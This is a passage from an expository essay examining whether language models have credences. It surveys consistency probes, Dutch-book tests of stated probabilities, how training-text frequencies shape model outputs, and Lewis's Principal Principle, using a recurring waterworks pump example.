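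If the list had two to eight entries, choosing the right one would take only one to three more bits of information. Questions that no human can answer could supply some of it. A feature that tracks human opinion should be uncertain on such questions, while a network with information that people lack might be confident. These questions would not rule out every alternative, because an estimate of the pump's physical chance of failure could also be confident about a crack that no inspector has seen.

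Robert Huben suggested in 2022 that language models may contain many features that look like truth from some character's point of view, because the models can play many roles. Farquhar and colleagues agree, and argue that features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help a network predict text from the internet. This is a reason to expect such features, but it doesn't show how many there are or whether a linear probe can read them. Fabien Roger provided some more direct evidence by constructing several different probes that all had low CCS loss and high accuracy.

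Farquhar and colleagues also proved two theorems about the loss. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. The probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero, the best possible score, even though the probe's answers only show whether each question has the property.

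The other theorem covers probes with intermediate outputs. Replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on any set of questions leaves a probe's loss unchanged. If the original numbers added up to 1.1, the new ones add up to 0.9, which gives the same squared error. For the confidence loss, Farquhar and colleagues use the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and the replacement only reorders these four numbers. So for any probe and any way of sorting the questions into two groups, some probe with the same loss sorts them that way.

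They had changed the confidence loss because the original only checks for numbers near 0, which biases it downward. For example, a probe that outputs 0.4 for both versions of a statement has a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. This is lower than the 0.25 for the pump's base rate, even though the base rate is coherent and two values of 0.4 are not.

The theorems show which probes the loss allows, but Farquhar and colleagues caution that they don't show which one training will produce. Most ways of sorting questions are far too irregular for a linear probe to compute from the activations. The researchers therefore had to run CCS to find out what it detects in practice.

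### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues used three models: Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion), and a version of T5 that its developers had further trained to follow instructions. They trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points. For comparison they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and k-means clustering, which divides the activations into groups. Neither method uses the laws of probability.

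In one experiment, researchers gave Chinchilla film reviews and tested whether the methods could recover whether each review was positive or negative. The methods did this well with ordinary prompts. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, and accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance. Many of the CCS probes instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly, and PCA and k-means also mostly found this difference.

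The researchers also tried a more natural distraction than ending prompts with "Banana". The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. All the unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion well and the sentiment of the review badly. The original T5 gave similar results, but with the instruction-trained version the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion about five times to get a similar effect.

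In a third experiment, the task was to name the topic of a short passage, and Alice gave no opinion about that passage. Half the passages were about companies. The prompt began with worked examples in which Alice, who dislikes capitalism, deliberately gave wrong answers for companies. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted the answer Alice would give for companies, and these probes were accurate on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly still found the real topic, and the instruction-trained T5 did well with either prompt.

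Farquhar and colleagues say they don't know whether the probes had found Alice's simulated credence. In the film experiment, for example, the probe may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one after Alice's name, a comparison that requires no model of Alice's mind. The results do show that a feature can satisfy the CCS loss, and be easier to find than truth, without being the network's opinion about the question.

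The results also suggest that the coherence requirement adds little. CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would, even though PCA has no such requirement. Scott Emmons had already calculated from Burns and colleagues' figures that PCA was about 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS. Most of both methods' success may come from comparing a statement with its opposite.

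Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30B using simple facts about science and companies, along with their negations, such as that the earth does or doesn't orbit the sun. Their linear probes reached losses of 0.002 to 0.004, so the outputs were almost perfectly consistent and very confident. But the probes were only 53 to 56 percent accurate, and the scoring rule guaranteed at least 50 percent. Levinstein and Herrmann could not identify another feature that the probes were tracking instead of truth.

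The same two philosophers tested ordinary truth probes, which they had trained on labelled statements without negations. Five of the six probes did worse than chance on negated statements. A probe that responded to the subject matter and ignored the word "not" would fail like this, and its numbers for a statement and its negation would seldom add up to 1. Adding 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, along with the unnegated versions of the test statements, did not help much. Checking negations can therefore expose a bad truth probe, but the CCS results show that a bad probe can also pass the check.

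### Newer searches

Several teams have since tried to make unsupervised searches more reliable. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the problem that the most prominent remaining difference between a statement and its opposite may not be truth. Its method groups similar pairs of activations and normalizes each group separately, which should reduce the influence of distractions like Alice's opinion.

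*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more ambitious method, internal coherence maximization, which searches for true-or-false labels that fit together according to the model. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or changes one at a time. A set of labels scores higher when the model can predict each label from the others, and lower for each contradiction, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled "true". The search keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

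Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on labels they found by searching for coherence. These models judged maths solutions and recognized common misconceptions as well as models fine-tuned on correct human-made labels. When the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written, the method reached 80 percent accuracy, compared with an estimated 60 percent for people. These results show that searching for coherent labels can bring out much of what a model has learned.

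These results don't show that the method finds a credence. A good estimate of how often men and women write in certain ways could be enough to solve the blog task, for example. Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected the method to fail. They decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and didn't tell the model. This rule is consistent, but the method did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect the sun with the quality of a poem. The method's labels have to be coherent, but which coherent labels it finds depends on which concepts are already prominent in the model.

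Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence directly in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They ran CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models, using data with prominent features other than truth that the methods could pick up instead. On school maths problems, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt indicated that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 when the tense changed.

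In a test on real political statements, the target was factual correctness, but every method except some combinations of many PCA probes gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their correctness. Requiring consistency would not have prevented this, because the negation of a left-leaning claim will often lean right, so labels based on political leaning can pass a negation test about as well as labels based on truth.

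Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with claims about what governments ought to do, which they wanted to score near the middle. If a method scored the political claims that way, nearly all the variation in its scores would come from the maths. The maths accounted for less than 60 percent of the variation for every method that had no labels for the task. The mixture was artificial, as they acknowledge, and they didn't test methods that fine-tune the model, so the full method of Wen and colleagues might have done better. Still, if a method's scores are as extreme for contested political claims as for maths, they are a doubtful measure of the network's confidence.

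### Betting against stated probabilities

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested the probabilities that language models give as answers. They calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning from a model that had to accept bets at its own stated probabilities. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session, without seeing its other answers.

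In one case, a model gave 0.4000 for a moderate fall, 0.3833 for a moderate rise, and 0.8167 for one or the other. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a unit of each separate bet and sells a third of a unit of the combined bet is sure to gain a third of the 0.0334 difference, or about 0.011 per unit staked. Andrews and Sarkar used a computer to find the combination of bets over all the events with the largest guaranteed profit. This profit equals the smallest distance d such that moving each probability by at most d could make the whole set coherent.

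The test covered 15 models and 100 combinations of stock and date. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002067 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding to four decimal places could explain at most 0.00005 of that profit. The more coherent models tended to make more accurate forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, though the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence.

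Most of the follow-up experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15. Its incoherence could grow about tenfold when the prompt included an irrelevant remark, such as a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent from someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting. Questions that linked two stocks or several days also raised it. When the model had to give all 14 probabilities in a single answer, the guaranteed profit nearly disappeared. Ninety-five percent of the answers were identical in all five repetitions, so the inconsistency across sessions was not mainly random noise.

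It is hard to draw conclusions about credences from these results. The single answer may have revealed a coherent opinion that separate questions obscured, or it may only have let the model make the numbers add up. Andrews and Sarkar say that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to its "true" beliefs. They also note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly coherent.

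The method of extracting a probability can matter as much as the model. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a model that its developer trained to return probabilities instead of text. They tested both on 160 short texts, each of which had to receive exactly one of three labels. For each label, they asked whether it applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to 1, and Jev's sum was off by 0.064 on average. Qwen's was off by 0.293 when they used the probability of the first word of its answer, and by 0.122 when Qwen wrote down a probability. Both Qwen figures come from the same network and the same questions, so where the two methods disagree about a proposition, at most one of them can be giving the network's credence.

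### When counts beat credences

Proportions from a count can pass such tests without being anyone's degrees of belief. Li and colleagues' texts included 100 that had each been labeled by a hundred people. Jev and Qwen both failed the negation test, but the shares of people who chose each label would satisfy it exactly, as would the shares from any single count.

The same thing happens with a measure of confidence that researchers use. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared three ways to measure the confidence of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. One was to ask the model for a probability, and another was to use the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" when the model checked its own answer. The third, SliCK, takes 16 answers to the same question and counts the share that agree. If 12 of the 16 answers are "Lima" and 4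 are "Quito", the confidence in Lima is 0.75.

The confidences in all the different answers to a question should add up to 1. The totals missed 1 by 5.055 on average when the model stated its confidence and by 4.132 with the true-or-false method, because the model gave many different answers confidences near 1. SliCK got a perfect score because shares always add up to 1. It was also much better than the other two methods at telling right answers from wrong ones. But a share of sampled answers is a frequency, and Matta and colleagues list the assumption that would make it a credence, which is that the model gives each answer at a rate equal to its credence in that answer. If a model with a credence of 0.75 in Lima always gives its best answer, all 16 samples will be "Lima" and Lima's share will be 1.

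SliCK did worse on questions with two steps, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Matta and colleagues told the model who the director was and asked only for the birthplace, reasoning that this question must be easier. In 31 percent of cases, SliCK's confidence was lower for the one-step question, and they concluded that the model was incoherent.

A coherent person can fail this test too. Suppose an engineer is 90 percent sure that Ortiz designed a pump, and she knows that Ortiz was born in Lima. She is then at least 90 percent sure that the designer was born in Lima. If a colleague tells her that the designer was really Meyer, about whom she knows nothing, she will be much less sure of the birthplace, and this violates no axiom of probability. Being told the right answer to the first step makes the second easier only for someone who wasn't confidently wrong about the first.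 The 31 percent therefore probably includes some cases in which the model was mistaken about the first step but not incoherent.

Even real incoherence can be a sign of limited reasoning rather than of having no opinion. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, points out that checking a set of probabilities for full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method avoids a steep rise in difficulty as the number of statements grows. Anyone who works out each answer as the question comes up will miss some connections. Suppose our engineer is asked on Monday how likely the pump is to fail this week, thinks of the hot oil and answers 0.70. On Tuesday a manager asks how likely it is to keep running until the end of the week. The engineer remembers a recent repair and says 0.40, without noticing that the two answers add up to 1.10, which would let a bettor be sure of winning 0.05 per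 unit staked.

The failure rate in the waterworks' records gives probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90, which sum to 1, so the bettor can't guarantee a profit. Someone who picked the most coherent numbers would choose the records over the engineer, even though only the engineer had considered this pump. Likewise, researchers who search a network for the most coherent set of numbers may find a failure rate that the network has stored and miss a credence that it has to compute from scattered evidence.

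Andrews and Sarkar's results are partly consistent with this. When they gave GPT-OSS-120B counts of how often past returns had fallen into each range, it became more coherent, perhaps because it could base its answers on numbers that already added up. When they instead told the model to count the returns itself and then apply its judgement, it became less coherent. Counts help only if they are correct and the model does not adjust them differently from one question to the next.

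These results don't make incoherence evidence that a model's probabilities are its degrees of belief. A model that a bettor could exploit for a guaranteed profit of 0.2 may just be bad at the task. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, the more coherent models were also more accurate, so coherence is useful in a forecaster. But good frequency estimates also make a forecaster accurate and coherent, even if they aren't its degrees of belief.

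*Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) warns that a model can also score well by declining to answer most of the questions, which lets it avoid contradicting itself. Developers can also train models to be coherent. *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, presents a collection of tests called CoherenceBench and a training method that penalizes a model whenever a Dutch book against it is possible. This method improved coherence more than training on the accuracy of the model's probabilities did, including on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. After such training, the model's numbers would probably be coherent whatever they measured, so their coherence would be even weaker evidence that they were credences.

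### Is a model that nobody can exploit a model that understands?

Dragonevskiy takes a more favourable view of coherence. He proposes that a model understands a set of words to the extent that no bettor can make a guaranteed profit from the probabilities it gives to statements containing them. He draws on a theory of meaning on which to understand an expression is to grasp which inferences it allows. If a model gives a high probability to "A is higher than B" and "B is higher than C" but a low one to "A is higher than C", it has not grasped what "higher" means, and a bettor can profit from the mistake.

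One advantage of the definition is that it comes in degrees, since it limits how many statements the bettor may combine and allows the bettor a small profit. A reasoner with limited time can therefore understand a word well without being perfectly coherent. Another advantage is that it requires a model to give the same probability to the same claim in different languages and formats. A test of the axioms on one set of answers would miss inconsistencies of this kind.

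Dragonevskiy proves that training a model to predict text can produce such failures. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. The first author writes formally 70 percent of the time, and the second 30 percent. A network that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal prompt and 0.3 after an informal one. Within each style, the probabilities of the claim and its negation add up to 1. But a bettor can sell the network a one-dollar bet on the claim for 70 cents after a formal prompt, buy it back for 30 cents after an informal one, and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true.

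Dragonevskiy accepts that style is evidence about who is writing, so one could argue that the network has done nothing irrational. But he answers that the style a user happens to choose is not evidence about the claim itself. His test is therefore useful for detecting simulated credences that shift with the imagined author. It would not detect a simulation of a single, unchanging author, or a failure rate that the network returns however the question is worded.

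His measurements of four small language models support part of this. Within a single format, the typical guaranteed profit was at most 0.024, below the 0.05 he had set in advance as the minimum for the problem to be worth pursuing. Between a Russian and an English format, the average profit was 0.151 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.064 for one with 7 billion. The larger model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities but not about the heights of mountains or the lengths of rivers. But it was also nearly certain of almost everything, so some of its apparent coherence came from overconfidence.

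He then trained the smaller Qwen model against a bettor that always chose the best available bets. This removed nearly all of the bettor's profit from statements and their negations, but in two of the four training runs the model became coherent but less accurate. Dragonevskiy says this can happen when the model answers 0.5 to everything, or when it becomes extremely confident in claims that agree with one another but not with the facts. When he also rewarded accurate probabilities on questions with known answers, eight of ten runs kept their accuracy, and the guaranteed profits stayed low. He accepts that coherence is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge, since someone who consistently believes that the earth is flat also gives the bettor no guaranteed profit.

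This is a reasonable account of one part of understanding, and a model that passed his tests across many topics and wordings would have mastered many logical connections. It is less clear that the model would have credences. A program could answer every question about failures and alarms, however phrased, by looking up the matching share in the waterworks' records. By Dragonevskiy's definition, it would understand "failure" and "alarm" perfectly, and someone who shares his theory of meaning may gladly accept that. But when the program returned 0.10 for a pump with hot oil in its bearings, that number would still be the share of past pump-weeks that ended in a failure.

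## Which frequencies does a language model carry, and what are they frequencies of?

A program that looks up failure rates can count records of pumps, but a language model learns mostly from text. Its initial training rewards it for estimating how often one piece of text follows another. These estimates obey the probability axioms, but they are about words, and they can differ widely from both how often people assert a claim and how often claims of that kind are true.

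### What the training rewards

The usual measure of error in this training is the cross-entropy loss. For each token the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave the token that came next and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.11 for a token that received a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 for one that received 0.1.

Suppose the words "This week the pump" occur ten times in the training text, followed by "failed" three times and "ran" seven times. If the network gives "failed" a probability of p and "ran" the rest, its average loss is

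−0.3 ln p − 0.7 ln(1 − p).

The slope of this curve is −0.3/p + 0.7/(1 − p), which is zero when p = 0.3. The loss is 0.61 there, compared with 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.76 at p = 0.1, so the network minimizes its loss by matching the share in the text. More generally, a model that minimized the loss perfectly would recover the distribution that produced the text, as Wagner and Abend (2025) explain in *Express Your Doubts*.

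Real networks only approximate this. Most long passages occur only once, so a network can't learn the frequencies by counting and has to generalize from similar passages. But the target is still a conditional frequency, the share of passages like a given one that continue in a particular way.

The logarithmic penalty is a strictly proper scoring rule, like the squared penalty in Joyce's story of the miser. The miser moves his number toward his credence because he wants to keep his dollar. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its number moves toward the frequency, whether or not the network believes anything.

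### Strings, claims and facts

One claim can have many wordings. "The pump failed", "the pump broke down" and "the pump packed up" each have their own frequency, and none of these is the frequency of the claim. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) formally describes the missing step from wordings to claims. Multiplying the next-token probabilities gives a probability for each complete phrase, but a separate map has to assign phrases to states of the world, and the network's output does not include that map. The map can be hard to specify, since it is unclear which state "the pump probably failed" belongs to. A thing can likewise have several names, so *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts mentions of a thing under any name separately from mentions under one particular name.

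How often people assert a claim also differs from how often it is true. Suppose the waterworks' pumps fail in 100 out of 1,000 weeks. Engineers write reports on 90 of the failures and on 18 of the 900 quiet weeks. Then 90 of the 108 reports, or 83 percent, describe a failure. A network that predicts these reports perfectly will give a failure a probability of 0.83, although pumps fail in only 10 percent of weeks. As a real example of this reporting bias, Wagner and Abend cite language models' bias toward describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

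Wagner and Abend cite a 2022 survey of American adults in which roughly 80 percent said the Earth was round, 10 percent said it was flat and 10 percent weren't sure. They argue that a model with access to the scientific evidence should not give a flat Earth a probability of 10 percent just because a tenth of the population believes in it.

### A thousand documents

Suppose 1,000 documents each contain one sentence. In 60 of them it is "The pump runs hot and leaks", in 40 it is "The pump runs hot", and the other 900 are about something else. Let A be the claim that the pump runs hot, and B the claim that it leaks. Then 60 documents assert "A and B", and 40 assert "A" alone.

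The values 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90 are coherent as frequencies of strings because each document contains exactly one of the sentences. A network that had learned them would give the opening "The pump runs hot" a probability of 0.10. It would then give "and leaks" a probability of 0.6 and a full stop 0.4, so the complete sentences would get 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 and 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04.

The same numbers are incoherent if we read them as probabilities of the propositions, because they make "A and B" more probable than A, although A is true whenever "A and B" is. A bookmaker could sell an agent with these credences a $1 bet on "A and B" for 6 cents, buy a $1 bet on A from the agent for 4 cents, and keep at least 2 cents whatever the pump did. Yet the network has made no mistake about the text, because a document whose only sentence is "A and B" doesn't have "A" as its only sentence, even though the two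 claims can be true together.

We could count every document that is committed to A, which gives A 100/1,000, or 0.10, and leaves "A and B" at 0.06. This removes the first problem, but no document denies A, so not-A gets 0, and A and not-A sum to only 0.10. If we count only the documents that take a position on each claim, A gets 100/100 and B gets 60/60. These numbers are coherent, but they give a probability of 1 to the pump running hot and leaking, merely because no document denies either claim.

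### Asking for a yes or a no

Another approach is to ask the model whether the pump runs hot and look only at the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Suppose these are 0.06 and 0.02, with the remaining 0.92 on other words. Dividing each by their total gives 0.75 and 0.25, which sum to 1 by construction, even for a network with random weights. Testing the axiom that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation sum to 1 requires a second question, whether the pump does *not* run hot. The "yes" probabilities for the two questions need not sum to 1, as happened when Qwen failed Li and colleagues' negation test.

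The most developed proposal of this kind is the Minimal Assent Connection, from Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) in *Are Language Models Rational?*. They begin with the probability of "yes" after "Is it the case that p?", where p is any proposition. Since a model can also agree by saying "sure" or "indeed", they add up the probabilities of all the ways to assent, including phrases of several words. They do the same for dissent, and leave out replies that do neither, such as a refusal to discuss the topic. The credence is then

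cr(p) = assent / (assent + dissent).

If assent has a total probability of 0.60 and dissent 0.20, the credence is 0.75. They suggest that counting only "yes" and "no" may be close enough in practice.

The proposal has the advantages of covering any proposition that one can put as a question and using only the model's own probabilities. It also doesn't make the model coherent by definition, because Hofweber and colleagues treat agreement between the answers about p and not-p as a norm that a model may violate, which is how philosophers usually treat coherence in human credences.

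The formula gives a number for any language model, but they treat it as a strength of belief on the assumption that the model has beliefs. They argue that a model trained solely to predict text generally has none. For such a model, the number may be only a frequency in the training text. Suppose that after a certain question in that text, 45 writers say yes, 5 say no and 50 change the subject. For a model that predicts this text perfectly, the formula gives 0.45/0.50, or 0.9, which is the share of yeses among the direct answers.

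Keeling and Street reject a rule of the same form because it leaves out words such as "probably" and "unsure", which express attitudes to the proposition just as "yes" and "no" do. Under this rule, a model that gives "yes" 0.09, "no" 0.01 and "unsure" 0.90 has a credence of 0.9 in the proposition. They also point out that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different numbers, and there is no obvious reason to favor one wording.

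Hofweber and colleagues leave phrases like "I am quite sure" out of their definition of a model's credence so that they can check whether the model's remarks about its confidence fit that credence. The check would be circular if the remarks helped define the credence. This reason seems reasonable for "quite sure", which accompanies a yes or a no, but it is weaker when the model's most probable reply is just "unsure".

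The formula also has a problem with models trained to give good answers, where beliefs are more plausible. Wagner and Abend argue that such training should concentrate probability on the best answer. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in p and says "yes" with probability q. By its own lights, its chance of answering correctly is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is greatest when q = 1. A model that had learned to maximize correct answers would therefore get a credence of 1 from the formula. Developers usually also penalize the model for moving far from its original probabilities, so a real chatbot's number may be a mixture of a text frequency and a decision about what to say.

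Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability instead, though they acknowledge that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) illustrate the choice with a question about Beyoncé's latest album. A model could answer "Cowboy Carter" with a probability of 80 percent, or it could always answer "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". They say it is unclear which expresses the model's credence.

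Hofweber and colleagues accept that their formula captures only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, and would fail for a model that lies. They report that when they trained a model on partly artificial text with a controlled amount of contradiction, its probabilities tracked that amount. They take this largely as a sign that norms of rationality are effective in the model, but a network that had only learned how often each claim appeared in the text would show the same pattern.

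### Frequency information inside the network

The simplest frequency a network could use is how common each token is across all contexts. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, whose training text is public. The less certain the model was about the next token, the closer its output came to the overall token frequencies. They also found individual units, which they named token frequency neurons, that pushed the output toward or away from these frequencies.

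Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, traced this to a simpler structure. The last step of a language model multiplies its final activations by a large matrix to get the logits. They found a single direction in the activations that this matrix turns into approximately the overall token frequencies. It appeared in every Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia model they examined. The model's output for a token w then has the form

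p(w) ∝ frequency(w)^λ × context(w),

where the second factor is the support from the context and λ measures how heavily the model relies on overall frequency. If the context supports two tokens equally and one is 100 times as common, the model favors the common one by 100 to 1 when λ is 1, by 10 to 1 when λ is 0.5, and not at all when λ is 0.

In Llama models reading Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as the text became more informative. In a small Llama model, λ stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words. In a larger one, it jumped back up when they switched to a different article halfway through.

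The models also use this information. When Liu and colleagues reduced λ by 35 percent in a small Llama model, it made 14.3 percent fewer errors on school maths problems. In one problem, the unaltered model followed "There are 4 friends" with a comma, left out the host of the party and divided the cookies among four. With a lower λ, the model chose the rarer word "invited" instead and included the host. But only two of the nine models they tested improved by a statistically significant amount.

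They call the token frequencies a Bayesian prior, and the formula has that form, but the prior is over which token comes next. A high value for the comma reflects how often commas occur in text, not how likely any claim about cookies or pumps is to be true.

Frequencies of names and facts are harder to find. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies how models get from a subject like France to a related answer like Paris. For some relations, a simple linear formula approximates this step well. How well it worked correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and answers appeared together in the training text. In the larger OLMo model, the approximation was nearly always very good for relations whose pairs appeared together at least 1,000 times on average.

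Merullo and colleagues then tried to estimate the frequencies from the quality of the formula. Their estimate of how often an answer term occurred was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70 percent of the time, far better than estimates from the model's output probabilities. For pairs of terms, which are closer to asserted facts, their estimates were barely better than always guessing the average.

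So a network contains more recoverable information about how often "Paris" occurs than about how often the text links Paris to France. The network need not compute a number for either, just as we can estimate a road's traffic from its wear even though nothing in the road counts cars. Frequency also doesn't fully determine what a model learns. *LMEnt* (2025) found that one model was also more accurate about pairs that the training text mentioned together by their explicit names.

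### When a count takes the place of an answer

How often a name appears in the training data can determine a model's answer to a question about the world. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models and asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but one large training collection mentions France about three times as often. Early in training, the models tended to choose the name they had seen more often. Later they tended to choose by position in the question, and with enough relevant training data they eventually learned to compare the areas.

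When the researchers made all countries about equally common in the ordinary training text, the early preference for frequent names became much weaker. This is good evidence that the frequencies caused the preference. The same phases appeared in the same order in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, though not every model went through all of them on every task. Even late in training, the small models were more accurate when the right answer was the more common name.

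Chan and colleagues measured each choice as a pair of probabilities for the two names, which necessarily sum to 1. An early model's high value for "France is larger" would therefore look like a coherent, confident opinion about area, even though it would mostly reflect how often the text mentions France. The shortcut has some value because larger countries tend to get more mentions. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) found a related pattern in fact-checking, where a statement's estimated frequency correlated with the odds that a model would classify it as not false.

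These networks seem to do more than reproduce frequencies. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), each maths problem appeared in the training text once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A network that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability.

When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct ones got between 43.5 and 48.8 percent, depending on network size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. When the errors were random, the largest network gave the correct solutions 59.0 percent, while the smaller ones showed no preference for them.

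These figures compare the correct solution with all the possible wrong ones. Comparing it with only one would be misleading. If a network gives the correct solution half its probability and splits the rest equally among 12 errors, each error gets about 4 percent, so the correct solution is far more probable than any one error but no more probable than all of them combined. Krestnikov also found that the correct solution got 55.6 percent against a single false rule of another kind in the largest network, so consistency alone doesn't determine which errors a network will reproduce.

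A network may also predict text better if it tracks truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) used news articles in which annotators had labeled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labeled false about twice as often as they would be by chance. One false statement is therefore a clue that others will follow, which a network that tracks truth can use. The evidence is indirect, because labels of this type record whether an article presents an event as real. If an article accurately reported that a strike did not happen, the strike would be labeled false.

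More training doesn't steadily favor truth, either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) showed models examples of obviously true or false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested them on surprising claims, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury is longer than a year there. As training went on, the models switched back and forth between following what is true and what sounds true.

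### Base rates and the case at hand

Even if a network overcame these problems and had accurate failure rates for pumps, it would still be unclear which rate applies to the pump in the file. Suppose pumps of its make failed in 20 of 200 recorded weeks, a rate of 0.10, and pumps that lift sandy water failed in 40 of 100, a rate of 0.40. This pump belongs to both classes. If only 10 of the recorded weeks come from pumps in both classes, the two rates don't determine the failure rate for such pumps, because they could have failed in all 10 of those weeks or in none.

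The philosopher Hans Reichenbach sensibly advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The narrowest class here has only 10 weeks, and someone has to judge whether that is enough for reliable statistics. Adding the pump's age and the smell of hot oil might narrow the class to this pump this week, which has no record yet.

A base rate can be right even when the less likely outcome occurs in a particular case. If a pump of this make fails in one of the 200 weeks, that failure is one of the 20 that make the rate 0.10. The figure 0.10 has no error as an estimate of the frequency, but as a credence that the pump would fail that week, it gets a squared penalty of 0.9², or 0.81. That credence may have been reasonable, but it was far from the truth about that pump.

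Still, an agent with no further evidence has good reason to adopt the base rate as its credence. Suppose it knows only the make of the pump, and so has to give the same credence p to a failure in each of the 200 weeks. The same calculation as for the miser's reports shows that its average squared penalty is lowest at p = 0.10. To use the base rate this way, the agent must know the rate, know that the case belongs to the class, and have no reason to think the case unusual. The last condition fails more easily than it seems to. If a technician pulled the file because something sounded wrong, or a worried manager asked a chatbot about this pump and no other, the fact that this pump was singled out is evidence about it. When all the conditions hold, the credence equals the base rate until evidence about the individual pump changes the credence.

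For a language model, the reference class is at first a class of texts selected by the prompt. After the heading "Incident report", the share of texts that go on to describe a failure may be 0.83, as in the earlier example. In a log with an entry for every week, it would be 0.10. A network that gave both numbers would be predicting both kinds of document correctly. To get a credence in F from the network, someone would still have to decide how strongly the heading was evidence about the pump.

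## When does a network track a chance instead of holding a credence?

A reference class stops mattering once an agent knows the event's chance. If you are certain that the next toss of a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, the coin's make and its past tosses should no longer affect how confident you are of heads. David Lewis made this a general rule in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). The rule makes chance and credence hard to tell apart, because a rational agent who knows the chance of an event normally has a credence equal to it.

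### The Principal Principle

In a questionnaire, Lewis first asks how strongly you should believe that a coin will land heads on its next toss if you are sure it is fair. The answer is 50 percent. Now suppose you learn that the coin's centre of mass is displaced, that it landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and that duplicates of it landed heads about 90 percent of the time. If you are still sure that the chance of heads this time is 50 percent, Lewis says that your credence in heads should still be 50 percent. You may be stubborn to remain sure, but the extra facts bear on the toss only by bearing on its chance, which you are already sure of. Lewis calls such a credence resilient.

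The general rule is the Principal Principle. Let C be any reasonable set of credences to start out with, before any evidence comes in. Let X be the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and let E be any evidence that is compatible with X and admissible at that time. Then

C(A | X and E) = x.

Evidence is admissible if it affects credence in A only by affecting credence about the chance of A. Lewis gives no exact definition, but he counts facts about history up to the time in question and facts about how chances depend on history as admissible, at least as a rule. A reliable witness who saw the coin land heads provides inadmissible evidence. After hearing the witness, you should be nearly certain of heads, although the chance just before noon was 50 percent. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* makes the same point with a crystal ball that reliably shows the future.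 Credence and chance differ in these cases, so a report of the outcome can help test whether a number is a credence or a chance.

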